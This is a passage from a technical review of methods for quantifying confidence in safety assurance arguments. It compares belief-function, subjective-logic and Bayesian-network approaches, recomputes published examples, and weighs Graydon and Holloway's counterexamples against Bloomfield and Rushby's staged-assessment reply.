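For an argument step with several subclaims, the argument's author has to decide what a false subclaim would mean for the parent claim. Cyra and Górski (2011), in *Support for Argument Structures Review and Assessment*, distinguish four kinds of step and illustrate two with a health service that receives data from patients' devices. The data are reliable if the devices and the transmission channels are both reliable, and unreliable if either isn't. Compliance with the European directive on medical devices also supports the reliability of the data, but a device that doesn't comply might still send reliable data.

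This distinction avoids the fallacy of denying the antecedent. The author declares whether a false subclaim refutes the parent claim or merely removes support for it, and this choice determines the formula. In the other two kinds of step, the subclaims either cover different parts of the parent claim or independently support the whole of it.

Suppose belief that hazard A is gone is 0.9, with no disbelief. After the failed test, belief that hazard B is gone is 0.2 and disbelief is 0.7. If assessors fully accept the inference itself, the formulas give these results for the parent claim:

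| How the subclaims support the parent | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One false subclaim makes it false | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| One false subclaim leaves it open | 0.18 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Each covers half of it | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Each supports all of it (Yager's rule) | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.64 |
| Each supports all of it (Dempster's rule) | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.03 |

Cyra and Górski use the first four rows, and Ayoub and colleagues use the third and fifth. If "safe" means that no hazard remains, only the first row is right for System S. The last row would be wrong for S even without the failed test, because eliminating hazard A has no effect on hazard B.

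Assessors who use Cyra and Górski's method choose words instead of numbers. They pick one of four decisions ("acceptable", "tolerable", "opposable" or "rejectable") and one of six levels of confidence, from "lack of confidence" to "for sure". That makes 24 combinations, although the four at "lack of confidence" all mean the same thing. The software converts the words with

$$\text{confidence} = b + d, \qquad \text{decision} = \frac{b}{b+d}.$$

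With evenly spaced levels, the first row of the table reads "with very high confidence opposable".

Counterevidence may stay in the final case, where a counterargument is a separate branch beneath the claim. The method swaps that branch's belief and disbelief, then combines it with the supporting branches using Yager's rule. Cyra and Górski write that two branches of equal confidence, one for and one against, cancel out and leave "lack of confidence". Their formula gives this result only if both branches are "for sure". If both have "high confidence" (0.6 on the evenly spaced scale), the result is 0.24 belief, 0.24 disbelief and 0.52 uncertainty, so the verdict is undecided but still held with some confidence.

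To decide how far apart the levels should be, Cyra and Górski recruited 31 final-year master's students in information technology. Each student judged the conclusions of five small arguments under ten different sets of assumptions, then repeated ten of the judgements. After exclusions, 24 questionnaires remained. On the confidence scale, the students' second answers differed from their first by about one level (0.84 to 1.03, as a root-mean-square average), and the formulas' results differed from the students' answers by about the same amount (0.90 to 1.10). However, the spacing was set using the same data, and agreement with students does not show that the students or the formulas are right about a system's safety.

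### Scoring what is missing

Ayoub and colleagues also divide steps by how much of the parent claim each subclaim covers. They use Dempster's rule for evidence that covers the same part of the claim and a weighted average for evidence that covers separate parts. Where two subclaims partly overlap, they apply Dempster's rule to the overlap and average the result with the rest. If nothing in the argument covers part of the claim, they assign that part entirely to uncertainty. They keep counterevidence in the score as "insufficient".

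The worked example is an argument that developers have dealt with all identified hazards. The case lists three hazards, H1 to H3, but the argument covers only H1 and H2.

| Step | Sufficient | Insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verification shows that H1 is gone | 0.800 | 0.100 |
| A fault tree and tests show that H2 is rare enough | 0.815 | 0.111 |
| The limit for "rare enough" suits only 80% of cases | 0.652 | 0.089 |
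| Average of H1 and H2 | 0.726 | 0.094 |
| Nothing covers H3, so two thirds remain | 0.484 | 0.063 |
| Nothing covers combined hazards (30%) or three unlisted hazards (half of all six) | 0.169 | 0.022 |

The final uncertainty is 0.809, and Ayoub and colleagues expect that an expert would probably reject the argument. That is the right decision, but the score in the "insufficient" column oddly fell from 0.094 to 0.022, even though the reviewer found one untreated hazard and three that are not on the list. The formula counts these gaps as ignorance, although the reviewer knows that the argument leaves hazards out. An assessor using this method would therefore have to watch uncertainty at least as closely as insufficiency.

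The method also assumes that pieces of evidence are independent. Ayoub and colleagues acknowledge that in many safety arguments they are not.

### Beta distributions and later variants

*Representation of Confidence in Assurance Cases Using the Beta Distribution* (Duan, Rayadurgam and colleagues, 2016) applies Jøsang's opinions to the entire argument. It combines the opinions on several subclaims with his formulas, which resemble the rules for belief masses, and the top claim may still have some disbelief. fortiss' *Quantitative Assessment of Assurance Cases* describes software that implements this approach by counting defeaters. In its example, the top goal covers two hazards and is labelled 15/29 because the developers have ruled out 15 of 29 defeaters. Goodenough and colleagues proposed the same count, but the software uses it to calculate belief, disbelief and uncertainty, even with 14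 defeaters still open.

*A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche, 2015) defines confidence with belief functions but uses a Bayesian network to carry it up the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby find its arithmetic similar, apart from some extra parameters, to the diversity rule for subclaims that independently support the same claim and to the partition rule for subclaims that cover separate parts of it. Those rules use only one number for each subclaim, its confidence, so counterevidence has to appear as weaker support rather than as a separate value for disbelief.

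Later work has broadened what the assessor can express. In *Confidence Assessment Framework for Safety Arguments*, experts give both a decision on each lowest-level claim and their confidence in that decision, so they can firmly reject a claim. *Safety Case Confidence Propagation Based on Dempster-Shafer theory* (Wang, Guiochet and colleagues, 2019) formally defines confidence for arguments in Goal Structuring Notation.

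These methods can require a lot of input. Diemert and colleagues describe a more recent one, by Idmessaoud and colleagues, in which an analyst supplies two values for each item at the bottom of the argument, forward and backward parameters for each link, and two more parameters for each parent. Idmessaoud and colleagues found that multiplying so many fractions could artificially strengthen or weaken confidence as it was passed up the argument. They have since proposed a version based on possibilistic logic, which reasons about what is possible and what is necessary instead of multiplying probabilities.

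### Giving defeaters their own place

A counterargument in Cyra and Górski's method attacks a claim. Some later methods also represent objections to the reasons for a claim. Herd and colleagues introduced two operations for this in 2025. A "refuting challenger" moves belief in its target to disbelief and leaves uncertainty unchanged. A "skeptical challenger" moves belief to uncertainty. For System S, the refuting operation would fit the failed test, since the test is evidence that the safeguard does not work. The skeptical operation would fit the objection that the test report describes an older version of the software. In Assurance 2.0, the claim would be "unsupported" in both cases.

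*Certus* (2025) presents a language for writing confidence calculations with fuzzy sets, which allow partial membership in a category such as "high confidence". It treats a defeater as a negative premise with its own degree of credibility, and a more credible defeater should reduce confidence more. The same researchers had earlier published 12 rules for adding defeaters to quantitative methods. Because users define their own formulas, nobody can prove in advance that every calculation will obey those rules, so the software checks the formulas immediately before calculating. This can prevent an objection from accidentally raising confidence, but somebody still has to judge how credible the objection is.

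### Updating confidence while the system runs

Counterevidence is hardest to avoid once a system is in use. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) describes how to update confidence during operation using safety performance indicators, which are measurements with a threshold attached to a claim. Its example is software that detects traffic cones at motorway construction sites.

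Before deployment, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106. The counting formulas turn this into a belief of 0.9558, a disbelief of 0.0434 and an uncertainty of 0.0008 for the claim about its performance. Herd and Heinemann then add some uncertainty by hand, because the quality of the test data is itself in doubt. During operation, the software repeats four steps:

1. It examines ten video frames. A frame counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance.
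2. It turns the counts of good frames and violations into an opinion about the indicator.
3. It merges this opinion with the existing opinion on the claim, which reduces uncertainty.
4. It applies the refuting challenger, which moves belief to disbelief in proportion to the evidence of violations.

In symbols,

$$\omega_c' = \neg\,\omega_{SPI} \boxtimes (\omega_c \oplus \omega_{SPI}),$$

where ω_c is the opinion on the claim, ω_SPI is the opinion that the indicator is satisfied, ⊕ merges evidence and ⊠ applies the challenge.

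The fourth step deliberately departs from Bayesian updating. Suppose two of the ten frames are violations. Adding them to the earlier counts would lower belief only from 0.956 to 0.955, because there are 2,440 earlier observations and only ten new frames. If the challenger instead moves a share of belief equal to the belief in a violation, here 2/12, belief falls to about 0.80, a drop that safety staff would notice. However, this method counts the violations twice, so readers should not treat the result as an ordinary probability.

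Herd and Heinemann tested the method in a driving simulator. In one scene the detector missed several cones, probably because other objects hid them. Belief in the claim dropped and then slowly recovered. By the end of the drive, both belief and uncertainty were lower than at the start. In a comparison of three drives, uncertainty turned mostly into disbelief on a drive with repeated violations and into belief on a stretch without any. Some uncertainty remained after the third, a short drive at night. The method therefore reacted as they intended, but the experiment did not test whether the confidence values predict accidents or future misses.

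Some details of the example need fixing before anyone relies on the numbers. The published monitoring procedure counts a frame with no cones in range as a success, so confidence in the cone detector rises even when there is nothing to detect. The simulator also supplies the position of every cone, whereas a real car would need another way to identify cones its detector missed. Herd and Heinemann assume that successive windows of frames are independent, which is doubtful for consecutive video of the same scene, and they plan to relax this assumption.

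A deeper problem is that the formulas use the detector's success rate as the belief that a claim about its performance is true. If the requirement were to find 90% of cones, 2,334 hits out of 2,440 would make the claim almost certainly true, provided the test data were representative. If the requirement were 99%, the claim would almost certainly be false. The counting formulas give a belief of about 0.956 in both cases. Counting would be more appropriate for predicting whether the detector will find the next cone.

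### Do these methods do three jobs at once?

Bloomfield and Rushby object that belief-function methods attempt "three different assessments simultaneously": whether the argument is logically sound, whether it survives objections, and how strong it is. They consider such methods plausible for judging how a piece of evidence bears on a claim, where they use confirmation measures. Higher in the argument, they think the reasoning is logical and belief functions represent it badly.

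Most of the methods predate this objection, but Ayoub and colleagues' paper contains a partial answer. They assume that a reviewer has already checked the argument for circular reasoning, missing context and contradictions. They also write that if a single premise is enough to defeat the argument, the reviewer can check it and reject the argument without any calculation. So much of the logical checking, including for the most serious objections, comes before the calculation in their method too. However, their worked example does not follow this advice. A hazard with no safeguard seems to be such a premise, but they average it in with the rest.

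Cyra and Górski could defend their method differently. Their assessors judge each inference separately from its premises, and classifying each step as one of four kinds captures some of the argument's logic. The method therefore does more than tally evidence for and against, though it doesn't establish that the argument is sound.

The objection is strongest against the top-level score. An uncertainty of 0.8 could come from a gap in the reasoning, an uninvestigated objection or a test campaign that was too short, and each needs a different remedy. Ayoub and colleagues reply, in effect, that a reviewer can trace the score back to its sources, as they do when they identify the missing argument for H3 as the first weakness to fix. That works, but the reviewer then has to examine the steps one at a time, much as in a staged assessment.

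The objection has less force for monitoring during operation, because a fleet operator can't suspend judgement on the whole case every time a car misses a traffic cone. Herd and Heinemann suggest using the opinions to trigger action, such as alerting people when disbelief passes a threshold or when a drop in confidence persists. People can then use the number to decide when to investigate, and still settle the objection separately.

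## Modelling the whole argument as a Bayesian network

Dempster's rule and the diversity rule both treat the sources they combine as independent, but evidence about software often isn't. Suppose the programmers of the safeguard for hazard B and the engineers who test it work from the same specification. A mistake in the specification could produce both a fault in the safeguard and a test that doesn't detect it. The best reason for using a Bayesian network is that it can show this dependence, which an argument diagram can't because its lines only connect a claim to whatever supports it.

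### Variables, arrows and tables

A Bayesian network has a variable for each uncertain matter, with possible values such as "correct" and "incorrect". An arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends directly on the first. Each variable has a table that gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of values of the variables that point to it.

Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with a claim that some software is correct, supported by testing. Their network has four variables: the specification *Z*, the system *S*, the test oracle *O* and the test result *T*. An oracle is whatever decides whether the output of a test is right, such as a list of expected results. Arrows run from the specification to the system and the oracle, because people derive both from it, and from the system and the oracle to the test result. The probability of any combination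 of values is then a product of entries from the four tables:

$$P(Z, S, O, T) = P(Z) \times P(S \mid Z) \times P(O \mid Z) \times P(T \mid S, O).$$

The missing arrows are also assumptions. No arrow runs from the specification to the test result, so once we know whether the system and the oracle are correct, learning more about the specification doesn't change the probability that the test will succeed.

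When somebody learns the value of one variable, software applies Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of the others. The updates go against the arrows as well as along them, so a failed test changes the probability that the oracle is correct.

### What a passed test is worth

In the example, the specification has a 99% chance of being correct. If it is, the system has a 99% chance of being correct and the oracle 95%. If it isn't, these fall to 50% and 2%. The last table gives the chance that the system passes its tests:

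| | Correct oracle | Bad oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Correct system | 100% | 50% |
| Incorrect system | 5% | 30% |

To judge the tests, we need to know how often an incorrect system would pass. Overall, the oracle has about a 6% chance of being bad. But if the system is incorrect, there is a 34% chance that the specification is wrong, and the chance of a bad oracle rises to 36%. An incorrect system therefore passes with probability

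$$0.64 \times 0.05 + 0.36 \times 0.30 \approx 0.14.$$

Someone who assumed that the system and the oracle were independent would use the 6% and get 6.5%, which would make the tests look more than twice as good at stopping incorrect systems as they are.

After a failed test, there is still a 68% chance that the system is correct, because the oracle is more likely to be at fault, with a 77% chance of being bad. If the engineers then establish that the oracle was correct, the system must be incorrect, since a correct system always passes with a correct oracle. All of these inferences follow from the network's four tables, and no rule for combining separate confidences would produce them.

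These figures are recomputed from the printed tables, because the published results don't match those tables. Bloomfield and Rushby give 33.07% for an incorrect system passing, but the two relevant entries are 5% and 30%, so the result can't be above 30%. The last two columns below are for an extended version of the network.

| | Published | Recomputed | Published, testable specification | Recomputed, testable specification |
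|---|---|---|---|---|
| An incorrect system passes | 33.07% | 14.05% | 13.33% | 7.58% |
| A correct system passes | 98.53% | 97.26% | 99.45% | 99.45% |
| The system is correct, after a pass | 99.49% | 99.78% | 99.85% | 99.91% |
| The system is correct, after a failure | 59.21% | 67.79% | 36.33% | 34.86% |

All eight published figures can be reproduced exactly if the calculations used the extended network throughout, with about 86% in place of the 30%. The 86% may come from a mistake in entering the table, since 30/(30 + 5) is about 86%.

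The extension adds a judgement of whether the specification is testable, meaning that tests derived from it would probably reveal its mistakes. The quality of an oracle is hard to inspect directly, but people can inspect the specification. A correct specification has a 95% chance of getting a high testability rating, and an incorrect one has a 20% chance. If the specification is correct and has a high rating, the oracle has a 99% chance of being correct. If the team tests only when the rating is high, the chance that an incorrect system passes falls by nearly half, so the lesson still holds after the correction. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that similar reasoning may explain why DO-178C requires developers to make sure each low-level requirement can be verified.

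### Replacing, copying or supplementing the argument

Some people build the network directly, without a separate argument. Bloomfield and Rushby place the SERENE project, Guo, and Hobbs and Lloyd in this group. Fenton, Littlewood and colleagues likewise modelled part of the assessment of nuclear software as a network in *Bayesian Belief Network Model for the Safety Assessment of Nuclear Computer-based Systems*. This approach can represent any dependence the modellers think of. But a table of probabilities doesn't contain the reasons for them, and assessors have no argument whose logic they can check. If nobody included a variable for a battery fire, the network for System S would still produce a probability of safety, and no sideclaim about completeness would prompt a reviewer to look for the gap.

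Others derive the network from an existing argument. *Towards Measurement of Confidence in Safety Cases*, by Denney, Pai and Habli, uses an argument for an experimental unmanned aircraft at NASA. The claim is that the autopilot correctly calculates the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The evidence is wind-tunnel data and datasheets for the air-data probe, an expert review of the specification, and a proof that the code implements the specification. Each variable in the network takes one of five values, from "very low" to "very high" confidence. The probability distribution for confidence in a claim is centred on a weighted average of confidence in the items that feed into it.

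Bloomfield and Rushby describe this method as automated. Denney and colleagues, in their draft, call construction of the network only "potentially automatable" and list dependence between lines of argument among the remaining problems.

Automatic construction leaves out the dependencies because they were never in the argument. A diagram of the testing example has three items side by side beneath "the software is correct": the specification is correct, the oracle is correct, and the software passed its tests. A program that turns each line of the diagram into an arrow will connect all three to the top claim but not to each other. If somebody then discovers that the specification is wrong, the probability that the oracle is correct stays at 94%, whereas in the hand-built network it drops to 2%. The generated network therefore needs probability tables but lacks their main benefit. Networks made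 from standard patterns have a similar weakness, and one by Zhao and colleagues hardly changes when confidence in the hazard list falls sharply.

Translating the argument into a network more carefully can correct some strange results. *A Probabilistic Model of Belief in Safety Cases* (Nesic, Nyberg and Gallina, 2021) derives a probabilistic model from formal definitions of an argument's parts, then represents the model as a network. It reports sensible values in scenarios where earlier methods gave unrealistic ones. Someone still has to supply any dependence that the argument leaves out.

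Bloomfield and Rushby keep the argument and build a network by hand only for a step whose subclaims depend on each other in complicated ways. They call building the network "a creative act" and suggest that trying to draw it is a good way to find out whether a step needs one. For most steps they would use their simpler rules. For common combinations of methods, they would rather have specialists develop a theory, for example by working out which kinds of fault a particular form of testing finds and which static analysis finds. Cases could then cite the theory instead of each needing a new network.

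### Does a second line of evidence help?

Safety standards sometimes recommend two separate lines of evidence, or "legs", in the hope that one will hold if the other is weak. A British defence standard, for example, suggested statistical testing and logical proof. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) uses a Bayesian network to calculate how much the second leg adds to confidence in the safety claim.

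Their claim is that a system fails on fewer than one in 1,000 demands. The first leg is a series of tests without a failure, and the second is a formal verification that the system meets its specification. The network resembles the one above, with two main changes. The system now has a probability of failure *s* instead of being simply correct or incorrect, and there is a new variable for the result of the verification, which depends on the system and the specification. Littlewood and Wright assume that:

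- With a correct oracle, the chance of *n* tests without a failure is (1 − *s*)ⁿ.
- A bad oracle never reports a failure.
- Any system passes verification against an incorrect specification.
- An incorrect specification makes high failure probabilities more likely.

They consider the middle two assumptions conservative. The model has 12 adjustable parameters, and they derived a general formula for the remaining doubt instead of running one set of numbers through a program.

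In one example, the specification and the oracle each have an 80% chance of being correct, and there is a 10% chance that both are wrong. If they were independent, that chance would be 4%. A successful verification alone leaves 12% doubt, 4,602 successful tests alone leave 7.4%, and the two together leave 6.2%, only slightly less than testing alone. Multiplying the two separate doubts, as the diversity rule does, would give 0.9%.

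Littlewood and Wright also give a more encouraging example, in which each leg leaves 12% doubt and the two together leave 4.5%. They describe the specification and oracle as positively associated. But the printed probabilities make the association *negative*, because the oracle has a 71% chance of being correct if the specification is wrong and only a 38% chance if the specification is right. It is hard to see why a bad specification would lead to a better oracle. The table shows the example recomputed with different associations between the specification and the oracle, keeping the overall chance that each is correct the same. The doubt from verification alone is 12.0% throughout.

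| Chance of a correct oracle if the specification is right | If it is wrong | Doubt from testing alone | Doubt from both legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38% (as printed) | 71% | 12.4% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 12.6% | 6.9% |
| 62% | 29% | 12.9% | 9.1% |

When the association is reversed, the second leg removes about a quarter of the doubt instead of nearly two thirds. This strengthens the paper's general warning about dependence but weakens its best example of the benefit of two legs.

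### When good news lowers confidence

The study found that, surprisingly, a successful test or verification can make people less confident. In one case, the assessor starts out 99.6% confident that the system fails on fewer than one in 1,000 demands. After 17,921 tests without a failure, that confidence falls to 66.8%.

The assessor in this case expects a good but imperfect system. If the specification is correct, the failure probability is probably around four in 10,000, which satisfies the claim but should produce about seven failures in the number of tests run. Seeing none suggests that the system might be much better than expected or that the oracle might be missing failures, and the probability of a bad oracle rises from 0.6% to 47%. The assessor also believes that a bad oracle usually accompanies a bad specification, which in turn usually accompanies an unreliable system.

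A second leg can do the same kind of damage even when each leg is good evidence on its own. Another of their examples gives these confidences in the claim:

| Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|
| None | 80.01% |
| Successful verification | 96.59% |
| 10,006 tests without a failure | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.71% |

Adding successful verification to the tests raises the chance that the specification is incorrect from 0.04% to 3.7%. Under the model's parameters, a system with an incorrect specification is certain to pass verification, while one with a correct specification has less than a 1% chance of passing, because it almost certainly has some fault, however rarely that fault matters. Passing is therefore evidence that the specification is incorrect.

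Both cases meet the same two conditions: a mistake in an underlying assumption must explain the success better than a good system would, and it must also make a bad system more likely. A confirmation measure would correctly give this evidence a negative score, because the evidence lowers confidence. But an assessor who estimated the probabilities without thinking about the oracle would probably give 17,921 successful tests a very positive score.

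Littlewood and Wright don't claim that real experts hold such beliefs. They note that some of the parameters look unrealistic, including near-certainty that the specification is correct. They also found no case in which testing lowered confidence when it was added to a verification that was itself good evidence. For the stronger claim that the system never fails, successful tests cannot lower confidence at all in their model. A perfect system always passes, so

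$$P(\text{perfect} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{P(\text{perfect})}{P(\text{pass})} \geq P(\text{perfect}).$$

### Filling in the tables

The tables soon become large. The simple testing network needs nine probabilities, and adding testability brings the total to 13. If every variable has five values, as in the aircraft example, the table for a variable with two incoming arrows has 25 rows of four independent probabilities, or 100 in all. Denney and colleagues avoid this by generating each table from a few weights. That saves much work, but a weighted average cannot represent how a bad oracle makes a test nearly worthless.

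Many of the entries also have little data behind them. For example, hardly anyone could say how often a bad oracle passes an incorrect system. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that their own numbers were "plucked from the air" and think the relationships between the variables matter more than the values. The next table is independent analysis and shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time in their four-variable network.

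| Change | An incorrect system passes | Doubt after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 0.22% |
| A wrong specification no longer affects the oracle | 6% | 0.10% |
| A bad oracle passes 86% of incorrect systems, not 30% | 34% | 0.53% |
| With a correct specification, the system is 95% likely to be correct, not 99% | 8% | 0.49% |
| The specification is 95% likely to be correct, not 99% | 23% | 0.85% |

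Confidence after a pass stays above 99% in every row, but the remaining doubt varies almost ninefold, and doubt is what matters for a critical system. The third row uses 86%, which seems to be the value behind the published figures. The difference more than doubles the chance that an incorrect system passes, yet a reader who looked only at the final confidence would hardly notice it.

Some results depend even more on a single judgement. In another example from Littlewood and Wright, the specification has a 20% chance of being wrong. The doubt left after both legs succeed is 0.02% if the oracle is certain to be correct when the specification is wrong, but 9.8%, more than 400 times as much, if the oracle is certain to be wrong too. An expert would have to judge how likely the oracle is to be wrong when the specification is wrong, probably without ever having counted either kind of mistake.

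Littlewood and Wright regard their results as a strong warning against naively trusting networks that people analyse only by entering numbers. They found the odd cases because they had a formula to explore, and even their simplified network was hard to understand. Nobody is likely to manage the same algebra for a case with 110 pieces of evidence, but teams can still vary the doubtful entries and enter each possible test result before running the tests. If a pass would lower confidence, they can check whether they really distrust the oracle that much or have made a mistake in a table.

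## Counterexamples to confidence calculations and whether separating the stages answers them

Littlewood and Wright found strange results by exploring the formula for their own network. Graydon and Holloway (2016), of NASA's Langley Research Center, looked for such results in other people's methods. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, they collected 12 proposals for calculating confidence, altered the worked examples that came with them, and checked whether the answers still made sense. For nine of the 12, at least one altered example gave an answer that did not make sense.

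Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of these failures come from scoring arguments without first checking them for soundness, and that their own rules avoid all of them. The reply works for some of the counterexamples, but others need a better formula, and a few remain in a milder form.

### How the study worked

Five of the 12 methods use Bayesian networks, six use belief functions or closely related techniques, and one uses weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway first tried to reproduce each method's published example. They then changed the evidence but kept the original weights and formulas wherever possible, so that a method's defenders could not easily dismiss a bad result as misuse.

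Three methods have no counterexample because the study could not test them. Two of the papers had no reproducible worked example, and the example in the third, by Hobbs and Lloyd, was unsuitable for altering. Bloomfield and Rushby write that all the methods examined can generate implausible results, which is a stronger claim than the study made.

Graydon and Holloway also looked for evidence that the methods work and found only two empirical assessments. One was Cyra and Górski's experiment with students. The other was a survey by Nair and colleagues, who showed their method to 21 safety experts and asked whether it would lead to more accurate assessments. Thirteen agreed and eight were neutral. The experts had only seen a presentation, so the survey shows that the method sounded sensible to them but didn't test its accuracy.

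### Strong evidence that hides a weak subclaim

Ayoub and colleagues' method averages over hazards. Graydon and Holloway extended its example to 21 hazards, with a mathematical proof that each of the first 20 had been eliminated and a fault tree and tests for the last. They then created two versions that each undermined the evidence for one hazard, and gave that evidence 0.05 for "sufficient" and 0.90 for "insufficient". In the first, the proof for hazard 20 was worthless because the wrong premises had been entered into the theorem prover. In the second, operating history showed hazard 21 occurring far more often than the limit allowed.

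| Version | Sufficient | Insufficient | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the evidence is good | 0.801 | 0.101 | 0.099 |
| The proof for hazard 20 is worthless | 0.765 | 0.139 | 0.096 |
| History contradicts the claim about hazard 21 | 0.777 | 0.127 | 0.096 |

The score hardly changes, and an assessor who accepted the first version would probably accept the other two. This would be dangerous if people took the score as a reason not to investigate.

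The same thing happens with other formulas. A method by Zeng, Lu and Zhong spreads belief over five levels of confidence. In an example about engine software with four safety requirements, it put 98.8% of the belief at "very high" when the evidence for all four was good, and still put 97.3% there when confidence in one requirement dropped to "very low". In Denney and colleagues' example of the experimental aircraft, the air-data probe is a critical part, but observations that the probe fails too often only moved confidence in the top claim from mostly "high" to mostly "medium".

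Duan and colleagues' method lets weak supporting evidence outweigh a failed test. Graydon and Holloway supposed that a proof gave 95% belief that some software was correct, while a failed test gave 95% disbelief. Combining the two gave 49% belief and 49% disbelief. Adding a code inspection that found no problems, with 60% belief and 40% uncertainty, changed the result to 51% belief and 47% disbelief. But an inspection could easily miss the problem that the test revealed, such as a wrong compiler setting.

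Cyra and Górski's method has almost the opposite problem when the parent claim needs every subclaim. In a counterexample with 20 hazards, the assessor was sure that four were under control, had "very high" confidence about 13 and "high" confidence about three. The method gave "very low" confidence that the system was safe. It gave the same result when the assessor was sure about 19 hazards and had almost no support for the twentieth, so somebody reading only the final score couldn't tell the two situations apart.

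### Redrawing the list of hazards

Engineers have some freedom to decide what counts as one hazard. They could list "battery fire" once, or list fires during charging, driving and storage separately. This choice should not affect confidence much if the system and the evidence stay the same.

The clearest counterexample concerns Yamamoto's method, which rates claims from −2 ("strongly unsatisfied") to 2 ("strongly satisfied") and averages them. Nine of ten hazards are rated 2, and the tenth is rated −1 because the only evidence is the opinion of the responsible engineer, who thinks the hazard probably isn't under control. The average is 1.7. Averaging this with another claim rated 2 gives 1.85 for the top claim, which rounds to "strongly satisfied". If the engineers describe the first nine hazards as a single hazard, the first average drops to 0.5 and the top claim to 1.25, which is only "satisfied".

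Graydon and Holloway make the same point with Ayoub and colleagues' method, but their calculation seems to contain a mistake. They merge the first 19 of the 21 hazards into one, which leaves three, and report that sufficiency falls from 0.765 to 0.079 while uncertainty rises to 0.868. These figures come from dividing by 21 instead of three. The correct values are 0.555 for sufficiency, 0.370 for insufficiency and 0.075 for uncertainty. Sufficiency still falls considerably, but uncertainty is no longer high, which was their reason for calling the merged argument unacceptable.

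Bloomfield and Rushby reduce the problem to two subclaims, with confidences of 95% and 50%. Their mean is 72.5%. If ten smaller subclaims at 95% replace the first one, the mean becomes

$$\frac{10 \times 0.95 + 0.50}{11} \approx 0.909,$$

or 90.9%, although nobody has learned anything about the weak subclaim.

### A hazard list that hardly matters

Zhao and colleagues turned their toy case for System S into a Bayesian network. They were 90% confident that hazards A and B had been eliminated and 85% confident that the hazard list was complete, and the network gave 89.460% confidence that S is safe. Graydon and Holloway changed only the confidence in the list. Raising it to 99.9% gave 89.996%, and lowering it to 0.1% gave 86.404%. (Bloomfield and Rushby print the lower input as 0.01%.) It is hard to believe that anyone who completely distrusted the hazard analysis would still be 86% confident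 in the system.

The reason is in one of the network's tables, which gives the chance that the premises are adequate:

| | Information about missing hazards is obtainable | It is not obtainable |
|---|---|---|
| The list is complete | 100% | 100% |
| The list is incomplete | 80% | 100% |

An incomplete list of hazards therefore lowers confidence by at most a fifth, and doesn't lower it if nobody could have found the missing hazards. But a battery fire is just as dangerous if nobody could have predicted it. Even in the worst case, confidence in safety cannot fall below 72% (90% × 80%). Zhao and colleagues themselves called the numbers in this table "very arbitrary".

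The published results also don't match the published inputs. They correspond to a 20% chance that the information is obtainable, while the inputs give 85%. With 85%, the three results are 89.98%, 87.7% and 74.7%. The hazard list then affects the result more, but 74.7% is still far too high when the list is almost certainly incomplete.

### Two failures of a different kind

The SERENE project's method has one variable for how often failures occur, one for how severe they are, and a third for safety, which depends on the other two. Graydon and Holloway invented two systems with four failure modes each. In the good system, the most severe failure has a frequency of 10⁻⁹ and the mildest 10⁻³. In the bad system, these frequencies are reversed. If we measure risk by multiplying each frequency by its severity and adding up the results, the bad system is about a million times riskier. (The study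 gives a risk of 10 for the good system, but its own figures add up to about 1.) The method treats the two systems as identical because they have the same set of frequencies and the same set of severities, and it doesn't record which frequency belongs to which failure.

In Nair and colleagues' method, an assessor judges a record of hazards partly by asking whether somebody independent checked it, whether there are records of who attended the workshops, and whether there is information on the staff's competence. Suppose everybody knows from long experience that two engineers are incompetent. They work independently and attended every workshop, and their files document their incompetence in detail. The assessor could answer all three questions favourably and conclude that the record is very trustworthy.

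### What Graydon and Holloway concluded

Graydon and Holloway claim that these ways of applying probability theory or belief functions are unreliable, but not that the underlying mathematics is wrong. They place the burden of proof on the people who propose a method, and see "no plausible justification" for using it to decide which critical systems to deploy or keep in operation without strong, direct evidence that its results are trustworthy.

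Graydon and Holloway accept that the counterexamples might be rare and that the methods might usually work, but they argue that a few worked examples cannot establish this. That would require a study of how accurately ordinary analysts judge ordinary arguments with the methods. They also do not accept that a doubtful number is better than none, because readers may trust it more than an equally doubtful opinion in words.

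### The staged reply

Bloomfield and Rushby answer the first group of counterexamples by pointing to the order of their assessment stages. If 19 subclaims are strong and one is very weak, assessors would not judge the weak one true, so the parent claim would be unsupported and the assessment would stop until somebody corrected the case. A failed test or a bad operating record would stop the assessment in the same way.

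They consider the second group contrived. They write that arguments over separate parts usually divide naturally, and that where engineers can choose how to divide them, confidence in the subclaims will change with the division. Their example is a test campaign divided into ten parts, each of which would give less confidence than the whole.

For the hazard list, they use both the logical check and a different formula. Assessors would reject an argument whose sideclaim had almost no support. For the other values, they multiply confidence in the subclaims, here 90%, by confidence in the sideclaim:

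| Confidence in the hazard list | Zhao and colleagues' network, as published | Multiplying by the sideclaim |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 89.996% | 89.9% |
| 85% | 89.460% | 76.5% |
| 0.1% | 86.404% | 0.09% |

They also limit what their numbers are used for. According to SRI's *CLARISSA Confidence Measures*, assessors do not use probabilistic doubt for the overall decision. Graydon and Holloway objected mainly to using a calculated value as grounds for putting a system into service, so this limit answers part of their criticism whichever formula is used.

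### Testing the reply

The following calculations are independent analysis, not Bloomfield and Rushby's. They keep the structure of the counterexamples but use weaknesses mild enough to pass the logical check. How much confidence is needed to accept a claim is a separate dispute, but 80% seems a fair test value because Bloomfield and Rushby use it for a subclaim in their two-hazard example.

Suppose there are 20 hazards, and assessors are 99% confident that each of the first 19 is gone and 80% confident about the last. They accept all 20 subclaims. The mean is

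$$\frac{19 \times 0.99 + 0.80}{20} \approx 0.98,$$

or 98%. But if S is safe only when every hazard is gone, nobody should be more than 80% confident that it is safe. If the judgements are independent, the right figure is about 66%. The logical check keeps out a subclaim at 5% confidence but not one at 80%, and the average hides the second almost as well as it hid the first.

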